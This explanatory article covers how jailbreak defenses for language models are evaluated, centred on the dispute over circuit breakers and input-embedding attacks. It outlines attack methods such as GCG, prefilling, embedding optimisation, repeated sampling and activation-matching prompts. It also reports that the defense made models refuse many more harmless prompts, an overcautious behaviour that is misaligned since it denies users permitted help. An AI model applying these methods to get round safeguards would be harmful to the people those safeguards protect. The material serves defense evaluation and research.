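# Disputes over which attacks count when a language model's safety defense is broken

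## What a threat model is and when a defense counts as broken

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Developers use safety training to make the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. They show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people rate highly. A jailbreak gets the model to comply anyway by rewording or disguising the request, or by changing the model's settings. Defenses against jailbreaks include further training, filters on the model's input and output, and fixed instructions placed before the user's message.

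A paper that proposes a defense usually reports how rarely attacks succeed against it. Often another team soon reports an attack that succeeds most of the time, and the first team replies that it never claimed to stop that kind of attack. Disputes like this have followed circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, and tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep safeguards in place after someone alters the model itself. Deciding who is right requires knowing which attacks the first team claimed to stop, and security researchers write such claims down as a threat model.

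### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. An attack is in scope if it falls within the threat model that the defense's designers claimed to defend against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses for image classifiers, lists goals, knowledge and capabilities; splitting capabilities into access and budget gives the four parts. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. If the designers name no attacker, they can answer any successful attack by saying they had a weaker attacker in mind. If the claim covers every attacker, it is false, because an attacker who may do anything, including flipping bits in the model's memory, always wins.

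An attacker's goal is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Success against a classifier meant a wrong label, while success against a chatbot means getting a harmful answer. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that human raters disagree about what is harmful, and that a chatbot can comply with a request but give an incorrect answer.

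Threat models conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a principle from cryptography named after Auguste Kerckhoffs. The defender may still keep small secrets that are easy to replace, such as a key. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets, and Carlini and colleagues thought that tests without adaptive attacks had very limited value. Researchers have not always followed this advice. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned known attack methods to 12 recent defenses for language models and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers that introduced those defenses had mostly reported rates near zero.

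Nasr and colleagues also sort access into three grades. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), sees its internal values and can compute how a small change to the input would change the output. The other two grades are black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In the less strict grade, the outputs include the scores the model assigns to each possible next word, while in the stricter one the attacker sees only the finished text.

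An attacker's access depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). The attack budget is the number of tries, queries or training steps, or the amount of computation, that the attacker may use. Some evaluators measure it in dollars. The research organization FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

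Two attackers show how far apart the four parts can lie.

| | Chat user of a closed model | Person who has downloaded an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful answer from this service | Harmful answers from a private copy, as often as needed |
| Knowledge | Whatever the developer has published, plus guesses from the replies | The full model, and usually the paper and code behind its defense |
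| Access | Black-box: text in, text out | White-box, with the power to change the weights |
| Budget | As many messages as the service permits before it limits or bans the account | The attacker's own time and hardware |

The developer of the closed model can watch the chat user and cut them off, but nobody can do that to someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls stop applying once the weights are public, and that a few steps of extra training can remove ordinary refusal training. The columns overlap somewhat, because some developers let customers fine-tune (train further) a closed model through its API.

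### Why a success rate needs a budget

The usual measure in these papers is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge that may be a person but is usually another program. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because researchers count goals met, not attacks that worked. If an attacker sends 400 messages about one request and succeeds once, the request counts as a full success.

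The measured success rate of an attack depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries then fail with probability (1-p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1-(1-p)^k. For p = 0.1, this is 41% for five tries, 88% for 20 and 99.5% for 50. A defender who tries each request once and reports 10% may therefore have measured the same model as an attacker who tries each request 20 times and reports 88%.

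Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which a new method of varying the model's output settings scored 0.89 on the Llama 2 13B chat model, against 0.31 for an established attack. The new method got 392 responses per request and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, while the established attack got a single response. With 392 tries, any request whose chance per try is at least 1% succeeds at least 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the output more random, and the success rate was 0.83. An earlier study that sent the same 160 requests once had found 0.31. Both figures probably overstate the danger, since many of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips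 on using adult dating apps), but the gap is hard to explain without the extra tries.

The formula holds for a single request, but the average over a whole test set behaves differently. Suppose half the requests succeed with probability 0.2 per try and the other half never succeed. The average after one try is 10%, as before, but after 20 tries it is only 49%, because half the requests still fail every time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in jailbreaking data, where each request followed the formula but a small group with tiny values of p slowed the rise of the average. That is why *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced an attack that keeps sampling varied versions of a request, could fit the average with a slowly rising curve known as a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) disputes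 that the fit is clean, which is a reason for caution when forecasting the result of 10,000 tries from a test of 100.

The tries must also differ from one another. If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, sending that input 20 times counts as one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses the attacker got.

Figures for current models come mostly from prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan put Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate at 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Plugging 4.7% into the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, so the measured rate does rise more slowly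 than the formula predicts, but the single-attempt figure is still a poor guide to the rate for 100. Comparing models at unequal numbers of attempts can also hide a difference between them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, but the first figure is for one attempt and the second is for 15. Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

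Even with equal budgets, comparisons of failure rates can mislead because the judge makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. The judge undercounts one model's failures and overcounts the other's, so it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

### Average-case safety, worst-case security and the rated safe

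Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. Average-case safety concerns whether ordinary users who customize a model for an innocent purpose will accidentally remove its safeguards. Worst-case security concerns whether any attacker can remove them. Random testing is suitable for assessing average-case safety but can badly mislead people about worst-case security. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker would search for the input that causes it.

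An attack success rate falls between the two, because it averages over requests but records the result of deliberate attacks on each one. It is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, since it reflects only the attacks that were tried. A reported rate of 0% means that the attacks in the paper failed, and a better attack can only raise the rate. Mathematical proofs of robustness would give an upper bound, but Schwinn and colleagues judge them mostly out of reach because language models are so large and natural language is so complex.

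Qi and colleagues think a defense need not hold against every conceivable attacker. They compare an honest limited claim to the burglary rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A burglar who gets in after an hour does not prove the rating wrong. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, so a buyer can tell whether that protection is enough. On this view, the provider of a safeguard for an open-weight model can either test it against the whole range of changes an attacker could make to the weights, or describe a narrower threat model and test thoroughly within that.

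The comparison works less well for models that people can download. Fifteen minutes of protection is worth paying for because it gives a guard or the police time to arrive. On a closed service, the developer's monitoring can interrupt an attacker in a similar way, but nobody interrupts a person working on a downloaded copy, and that person can then share the altered model with everyone else. Nasr and colleagues are stricter about time for a different reason. They assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to measure the defense, not the attacker's limits. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the cryptographer's sense. Schwinn and colleagues would rather include computing cost in the threat model because, they argue, real attackers have to pay it.

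### Four things that can disagree within one paper

A paper about a defense states a threat model, reports the attacks its authors ran, and makes a headline claim in its title or abstract. These can differ from one another and from the setting in which people will use the model, even when the authors are careful about any one of them.

A defense's tests can be narrower than its stated threat model. Qi and colleagues describe a tamper-resistance paper whose threat model covered fine-tuning in general, but whose experiments covered only a modest range of learning rates (the size of each training step). The paper listed high rates as a limitation. A headline claim can be broader than both the tests and the threat model, as when an abstract claims "robustness" and the qualification appears pages later. A result that is accurate in the setting where it was measured may also not hold in another.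 VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own documentation that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all of 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%.

Two teams can argue at length about whether a defense is broken while talking about different parts of the same paper. In loose usage, a break is any published result in which an attack succeeds far more often than the defense's paper reported. Carlini and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which attackers must stay within the threat model stated in that paper. They call an attack from outside it "important and useful research", because it may show that the defense has little practical value, but say it "is not a break of the defense".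 The rule is fair to authors who state their limits plainly, but it does little for a user who read only the abstract, and it doesn't settle whether the threat model was sensible.

### The image-classifier precedent

Researchers had both arguments years earlier over image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) examined two defenses from that year's CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They used existing techniques to cut the accuracy of both defended classifiers to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255.

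One of the two papers used "white-box" in an unusual sense, to mean an attacker who knows the classifier fully but does not know that a defense is in place. Earlier work by Carlini and a colleague had called this an oblivious attack. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers is not useful, since any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be there. They added that the earlier work had defined this attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against someone so weak. The paper's claim failed despite the published definition, because nobody could name a real attacker who fitted it.

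Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint about the whole field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They counted well over fifty papers that assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly, but they could not find a real system whose attackers faced that restriction. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They also acknowledged that a realistic threat model can be narrower than the standard one. For example, a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, so it can be reasonable to assume that an attacker can make only a few queries.

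They then took the best available defense for images of handwritten digits, which no one had yet broken under its own threat model, and altered the background pixels as much as they liked while leaving the digit readable. The defended classifier was 0% robust to these changes. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues published the next year, this would not count as breaking the defense, but it would be the result that mattered to anyone hoping to filter forbidden pictures.

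Some researchers have argued for narrow threat models. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, added a note to the 2018 one saying that research on tiny changes can be useful basic science with security benefits later. Carlini and colleagues argued that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, so passing the narrow test is at least necessary for security. In that setting, attacks had a clear limit, a maximum change per pixel that both sides could compute. Schwinn and colleagues observe that research on language models has no such agreed constraint on the input, so researchers who propose a defense have to state the limits of their claim in words.

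## Attacks on input embeddings and the circuit-breaker dispute

An attacker who holds a language model's weights can closely imitate earlier attacks on image classifiers by changing the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, instead of the text itself. In 2024 researchers disagreed about how much such an attack should count. Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, a paper for that year's NeurIPS machine learning conference, reported that their defense held up well against every attack they tried, including one of this kind. In July Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a modified version of the same attack succeeded on every request.

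### How circuit breakers work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model produces a new list of numbers for each token, called a representation, which encodes what the model has computed from the text so far. Zou and colleagues assume that a model has to pass through certain representations to write, say, instructions for a bomb. Refusal training teaches the model to open its answer with a refusal but leaves these harmful representations in place, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the model's processing once it enters those representations, so that the harmful text stops or turns into nonsense.

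The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains text that produces harmful representations in the model. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers to them, then removed any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests on which they later tested the defense. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that models tend to refuse by mistake. Models that already refuse well, like Llama-3-8B, were harder to train this way because a harmful request usually triggers a refusal. For such models, Zou and colleagues deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. For Llama-3, they also added examples of proper refusals to the retain set.

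They then freeze the original model and train a copy of it, changing the copy only through small add-on matrices of weights. Both models read the same text, and the training compares their representations at two layers. For a text x_s from the circuit breaker set, the rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_cb(x_s)))

Here rep_orig and rep_cb are the representations in the original and in the copy, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training reduces the loss, so it turns the copy's harmful representations away from the original's until the two are perpendicular. The maximum with 0 removes any reward for turning them further. For a text x_r from the retain set, the retain loss is the distance between the two representations:

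L_r = ||rep_orig(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r)||

The loss L_r keeps the copy close to the original on harmless text, and L_s drives the rerouting. At step t of T, training minimizes L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T), c_r = α·t/2T and α is a constant. At the start, the copy is identical to the original, so L_s is 1 and L_r is 0. All the weight is on rerouting at that point, and by the last step the two losses have equal weight. The run took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

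This training uses no attacks, and Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic". They argue that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". An attacker may elicit the output with a made-up story, a translation or a string of odd characters, and the circuit breaker should activate in each case. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains the model on known attacks and often fails against new ones.

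The argument depends on how well the training texts cover the harmful representations. Zou and colleagues tested this by training versions of Llama-3-8B on one category of harm at a time. The version trained only on cybercrime had an average ASR of 4.4% on cybercrime requests but 80.1% on misinformation. They acknowledge that the method needs to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, but write that the possible inputs can remain unknown. A less discussed assumption is that training only on text is enough, although an attacker with the weights can give the model inputs that no text produces.

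### How an embedding attack works

Before the first layer, a language model looks up each token in a table that gives every entry in its vocabulary a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. People who type messages can only use embeddings from this table, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the table and feed in any numbers, including ones that match no token.

An input embedding attack appends a block of vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request. Zou and colleagues used 20 vectors. The attacker chooses an opening for the answer in which the model agrees to help, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues. At each of hundreds of steps, the attacker calculates how each number in the block should change to make that opening more probable, then adjusts all the numbers slightly. The text attack GCG has the same objective but is far slower because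 it has to search among real tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the embedding attack that Zou and colleagues used, reported average computing times of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds across five models, against more than three minutes for every text attack in its tests. Unlike the image attacks, which had a maximum change per pixel, the embedding attack has no limit on how far the numbers can move.

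A chat user can't attack the input embeddings. The developer converts the user's text to embeddings on its own computers and keeps private the weights needed to compute the attack. An attacker could run the attack on an open-weight model instead, but couldn't type the result into a chat window because the optimized vectors don't correspond to words. When Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues replaced each vector with the nearest real token, the attack stopped working.

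They did find an indirect route. They optimized one block of vectors that made the Llama 2 chat model comply with harmful requests in general, then had the compromised model write jailbreaks in plain text. With 200 of these jailbreaks for each new request, the attack success rate was 43.6%. Without the vectors, Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks, and the rate was 0%. An open-weight model can therefore help someone attack through text, but any capable model without safeguards might write the jailbreaks equally well, so the experiment is weak evidence that a weakness to embedding attacks carries over to text.

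### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two small open-weight chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after adding circuit breakers. They used a program to judge the answers to the HarmBench requests and checked its judgments by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
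|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual | Uses jailbreaks that people wrote | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | Improves jailbreak texts automatically | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | Reuses jailbreaks that a program found on another model | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | Has another language model rewrite the request | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
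| GCG | Appends tokens chosen with the help of the weights | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual | Translates the request | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | Writes the opening of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | Optimizes vectors in place of words | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE | Shifts internal values that govern refusal | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

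Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral-7B and 90% on Llama-3-8B, and the models lost less than 1% on tests of general ability. Against an earlier Mistral model adversarially trained to resist GCG, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time and the embedding attack 46.3%. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with related methods. Every attack in the table had a 0.0% success rate against Cygnet except the embedding attack, which reached 7.9%.

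The Mistral column should have raised doubts about the embedding attack. The attack uses the full weights and can set embeddings to any values, yet its 15.7% success rate was lower than those of PAIR (23.3%) and TAP-T (17.5%), which only send text. An attacker with that much more freedom should normally do at least as well. The comparison is imperfect because PAIR rewrites the whole request while the embedding attack only adds to it, but the order suggests that the embedding attack was well below its full strength.

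A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses too much, and one that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%. On a sample of harmless real conversations, Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent test by Thompson and Sklar, found that the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% on harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. Some of the defense's resistance therefore came with more refusals of harmless prompts, which the general ability tests missed.

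### The re-evaluation

Schwinn and Geisler changed the embedding attack's optimizer (the rule for adjusting the vectors at each step) and the text from which the vectors start. These changes raised the attack success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. They then generated 20 answers per request and counted the request as a success if any answer was harmful, which raised the rate to 100% on both models.

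Their optimizer uses only the direction in which each number should move, not the size of the calculated change. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues had compared four optimizers and found this one the most stable. It may suit circuit breakers especially well, though the explanation is a guess: Zou and colleagues observed that representations often grow sharply when a breaker trips, which could make the calculated changes erratic in size. The modifications appear to improve the attack generally, and none targets the rerouting itself.

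The 15.7% and 57.2% figures both allow one answer per request, so the increase between them reflects a better attack. The further increase to 100% comes from extra tries. Extra tries probably help more against circuit breakers than against ordinary refusals. The original attack stopped optimizing once the agreeable opening was probable enough, and a model with circuit breakers can write that opening and then lapse into gibberish. With 20 answers to choose from, the attacker needs only one that stays coherent.

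More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mislabels 5% of harmless answers as harmful, it will produce at least one false alarm among 20 harmless answers 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Answers that start out helpful and then become incoherent are an obvious source of these errors. The 100% figure may therefore overstate how often the attacker gets something usable, while the single-answer figures are much less affected.

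*Soft Prompt Threats* also reports a 100% success rate on both models with circuit breakers, again counting a request as a success if any of 20 answers was harmful. In a more demanding test, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues optimized one block of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tried it on the other half. It succeeded on 97.5% of them for Mistral-7B and 96.25% for Llama-3-8B, so an attacker can prepare the vectors once and reuse them. They allowed 2,000 optimization steps on the models with circuit breakers and 200 on the others, so the defense may have made the attack require somewhat more computation. Schwinn is an author of both papers, so the two results are not independent confirmations.

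The independent evidence is thin. *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, by Nafis, is an undated, single-author preprint that had not yet passed peer review, and it tested the embedding attack only on Mistral-7B. Nafis first repeated the original embedding attack and got 18.3%, close to the published 15.7%, so the original figure seems accurate for the attack as configured. Nafis's version of the Schwinn and Geisler attack reached 52.8%. The preprint lists 20 answers per request but doesn't make clear whether the 52.8% counts requests or single answers. The result is fairly close to the 57.2% if it counts answers, but far short of 100% if it counts requests.

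Nafis also checked 250 of the judge's decisions by hand and found 16% of them wrong. If the checked cases are typical and every error inflated the rate, the corrected rate would be about 37%, still twice that of the original attack. The preprint is careless in places. For example, its section on harmless prompts states that circuit breakers lowered the refusal rate, but the figure shows a large rise. The preprint supports the conclusion that the original test underestimated the vulnerability, but it does not confirm the 100% figure.

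### Whether the attack was in scope

The circuit-breaker paper offers support for either answer. The caption of the results table calls the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". The introduction, however, presents resistance to embedding and representation-space attacks as a main finding, and describes these attacks as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". The summary chart has a bar for embedding attacks, and the averages of 9.8% and 3.8% include them.

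The limitations section narrows the claim to attackers who want harmful content and to single-turn conversations, but it doesn't exclude attackers who have the weights. In the conference's required checklist, Zou and colleagues also write that their work focuses on "introducing safeguards to existing open-weight models", and outsiders can run embedding attacks on such models.

Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack matters mostly for open models. This concedes little, given the checklist and the fact that anyone could download the Mistral model with circuit breakers that Nafis tested. Under the strict rule from Carlini and colleagues, a break must stay within the defenders' own threat model. By that rule, the re-evaluation seems to break one claim. Zou and colleagues ran this attack and cited its low success rate as evidence of robustness, so the much higher rate for a better-tuned version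 contradicts that claim. The re-evaluation does not affect their claims about text attacks.

There is still a case for the word "unrealistically". A person who wants harmful answers from a small open-weight model doesn't need to defeat circuit breakers, because they can download the original Mistral-7B, which complied with 57.8% of the harmful requests without any attack. Breaking the defended version makes sense only if its developer never releases an undefended one. Schwinn and Geisler also report that their attack succeeds 100% of the time against the undefended models, so the defended and undefended models may be about equally vulnerable to an attacker who can edit embeddings.

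### What a 100% result shows about text attacks

Schwinn and Geisler defend the embedding attack as a sanity check, a test worth running on a defense even if few real attackers could carry it out. The model converts every text prompt into embeddings, so an embedding attacker can enter anything a text attacker can type. If no embeddings of a given length could get a harmful answer, no text of that length could either, including jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet. A low success rate under a strong embedding attack would therefore be better evidence of robustness than a low rate against any list of known jailbreaks, which explains why the original 15.7% and 9.6% looked so promising.

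The reasoning works in only one direction. A high success rate shows that some input embeddings get a harmful answer, but those embeddings need not correspond to any words. The improved embedding attack succeeded on 100% of requests against every undefended model, while GCG, a text attack, succeeded on 88.7% against the undefended Mistral-7B and 44.5% against the undefended Llama-3-8B. The embedding results therefore can't help predict which model will better withstand text attacks. When Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues tested the models with circuit breakers, only their embedding attack got past the defense. Evidence that text can break the defense has to come from text attacks, such as those in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which found the defense moderately vulnerable when attackers aimed for different response openings.

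The 100% is therefore nearly useless for predicting how well text attacks will work. It matters much more for another claim in the circuit-breaker paper. Zou and colleagues contrast their method with defenses that patch particular weaknesses, and write that circuit breakers make models safer by removing "their ability to produce harmful outputs". If some input still gets a harmful output, the model still has that ability and the training has only made it harder to reach. This is true even if the attacker is unrealistic, because the claim is about what the model contains, and the embedding attack doesn't change the weights. However, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues acknowledge, the judges don't check whether an answer is correct, so the results don't prove that accurate dangerous knowledge survives.

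A sanity check that every known model fails can't rank defenses, so it has limited use as a general benchmark. It is useful when a paper reports that its defense passes, as in the circuit-breaker case, because one stronger attack is then enough to show whether the pass came from the defense or from a weak attack.

### Claiming credit for an attack called unrealistic

It is reasonable to test a defense against a stronger attacker than anyone expects to meet, because if the defense holds, weaker attackers should fail too. On this reading, the caption and the introduction of the circuit-breaker paper are compatible, since an unrealistic attacker can still be a good stand-in for the worst case. But if 9.6% counted in favor of circuit breakers, then 51.7% from the same kind of attack, with the same single answer per request, has to count against them. Otherwise, defenders could report the attack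 when it fails and call it out of scope when it succeeds, and no result would count against the defense.

The new embedding results moderately weaken the paper's overall case. Replacing the original embedding figures in the table with Schwinn and Geisler's single-answer figures raises the average ASR from 9.8% to 13.9% for Mistral-7B and from 3.8% to about 8% for Llama-3-8B. The undefended models averaged 76.7% and 38.1%, even with the weaker version of the embedding attack. Circuit breakers therefore remain a large improvement on refusal training alone against the attacks in the table. But the embedding results no longer justify inferring that the defense would withstand untried attacks, and that inference was the strongest support for calling it attack-agnostic.

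Zou and colleagues were more careful when they reported results for harmfulness probes, small classifiers that read the model's representations and stop the answer when they detect harmful content. On Mistral-7B, the better of two probes held the embedding attack's success rate to 13.0%, slightly below the 15.7% for circuit breakers. They warned that this was a weaker test because the attacker didn't know about the probe and didn't optimize against it. The embedding attack on circuit breakers did optimize against the defended model, but with only one choice of optimizer, starting point and stopping rule. Zou and colleagues could have added a similar note beside that result to show readers how much the rate depended on those choices.

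Schwinn and Geisler thank the circuit-breaker authors for their help. The version of the circuit-breaker paper in the NeurIPS proceedings, which came out after the re-evaluation, still gives 15.7% and 9.6% in the embedding row and keeps both descriptions of the attack. It doesn't cite the re-evaluation or mention that the row is disputed.

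## How much the attacker may know, query and spend

Researchers disagree about how hard an attacker may try, as well as about what the attacker can change. Suppose a defense raises the number of tries that a jailbreak needs from 10 to 400. Someone who judges defenses by how much effort they demand of attackers will count that as a success, since many attackers will give up or lose their accounts before the 400th try. But a patient attacker still gets the answer, so the defense is broken if it is judged by the worst case.

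In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow a standard from classical security, which rates a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to breach it. They think a defender should make attacks take enough effort to deter realistic attackers, and doesn't need perfect robustness. Nasr and colleagues hold to the worst-case standard, so they put no limit on the attacker's computing power.

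### Predictions about circuit breakers

In 2024, soon after the circuit-breaker paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger posted a critique on an online forum. He gave an 80% chance that someone would find good text-only jailbreaks within three months for any openly released version of Cygnet, the most robust model in the paper. For a version available only through an API, he gave 50%. He said most of the other 50% covered cases where few people cared enough to attack the model or the company checked its customers' identities closely, rather than cases where the defense held up against serious attacks.

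A co-author of the circuit-breaker paper was puzzled by the 80% figure, which implied a 20% chance that nobody would find a jailbreak in three months. The co-author said that would be the most amazing advance in robustness ever, and that lasting more than a day would already be "a tremendous advance". The co-author added that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, that experienced jailbreakers it had invited had a very hard time, and that it had claimed only to make jailbreaks harder, not to solve them.

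This is the cost standard, and it is weaker than the paper's own claims that the method is attack-agnostic and removes a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Roger and the co-author seem to have expected much the same thing to happen to the model. Roger wrote that the authors would probably agree with most of his predictions and that he mainly objected to the hype.

According to a commenter in a later thread, a jailbreaker who posts on X as elder_plinius produced the first public jailbreak of Cygnet in three hours, apparently counted from its public release. That is less than the co-author's figure of a day. Time to first break is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, though, because it depends on who tries and how many people care, as Roger's explanation of his 50% implies. Three hours of a specialist's work may be more than most users would spend. Measuring how much time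 the defense added would also require the same person's time on the undefended Llama-3-8B.

About a month later, Roger publicly acknowledged that other predictions of his had failed. He had given a 70% chance that harmfulness probes, small classifiers that run on a model's representations, would match or beat circuit breakers when trained on the same data. After Zou and colleagues released their code and probe results, he spent a day running his own experiments and marked this prediction false. The probes did much better than the paper's older baselines but significantly worse than circuit breakers. He still thought probes would match circuit breakers if they received equal effort.

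He had also given a 50% chance that placing optimized text both before and after a request, rather than only after it, would make GCG about four times faster at finding a comparable attack, but that failed too. In a related test of embedding attacks on 50 prompts, vectors placed before the request succeeded against the defended model 56% of the time and vectors placed after it 50%, a difference too small to mean anything. Against the undefended model the rates were 82% and 81%. His rates for the defended model were far above the published 9.6%. He later traced the gap to his relying on the automated judge alone, whereas Zou and colleagues had also checked its verdicts by hand.

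Both failed predictions were about relative difficulty. One compared the defense with a simpler one, and the other estimated how much easier a particular trick would make an attack. The prediction that someone would break Cygnet seems to have come true, if one specialist's success counts as a good jailbreak. Roger still had doubts about Cygnet but thought it more likely than before that its robustness was real.

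### One broken example and the attacker's burden

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, by Confirm Labs, attacks the released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 in two ways. Both use the model's weights to choose the words of a prompt, but the finished prompt is ordinary text.

The simpler attack changed the target text, the opening that GCG tries to make more probable. Confirm Labs tried several openings, and the fourth, which was specific to the request instead of a stock phrase of agreement, worked. The group rated this a moderate vulnerability. For the other attack, which has no target text, the group altered a copy of the model so that it complied with harmful requests, then searched for a prompt that would make the defended model's internal activations resemble the copy's. This broke the defended model easily, even when the group required the prompt to read as fluent text, and the group rated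 it a high vulnerability.

A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had tuned the choice of opening on one request and tested it on the same request. Such a test is weak evidence of how much work the defense adds for an attacker. The commenter would consider circuit breakers a very strong defense if GCG needed four times as many runs per success, with an opening picked by hand for each request, and still succeeded only inconsistently. The commenter also warned that jailbreaks often look successful but fail on requests that need detailed technical knowledge.

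A member of Confirm Labs replied that a robustness method calls for worst-case evaluation, so a single case can be informative. That is right when the claim is that a kind of attack doesn't work, since one counterexample refutes it. But a single case isn't enough to estimate how much the defense increases the attacker's work, which would take many requests and a count of runs on the defended and undefended models. The attack needed only four openings, which is mild evidence that the increase was small, at least for that request.

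Confirm Labs did not claim that real attackers would have white-box access. It noted that anyone with an open model's weights can get harmful answers more easily by fine-tuning the model, so it saw jailbreak research as mostly about closed models. It considered access to the weights legitimate when testing closed models because the developer has that access and can use it to find weaknesses before users do.

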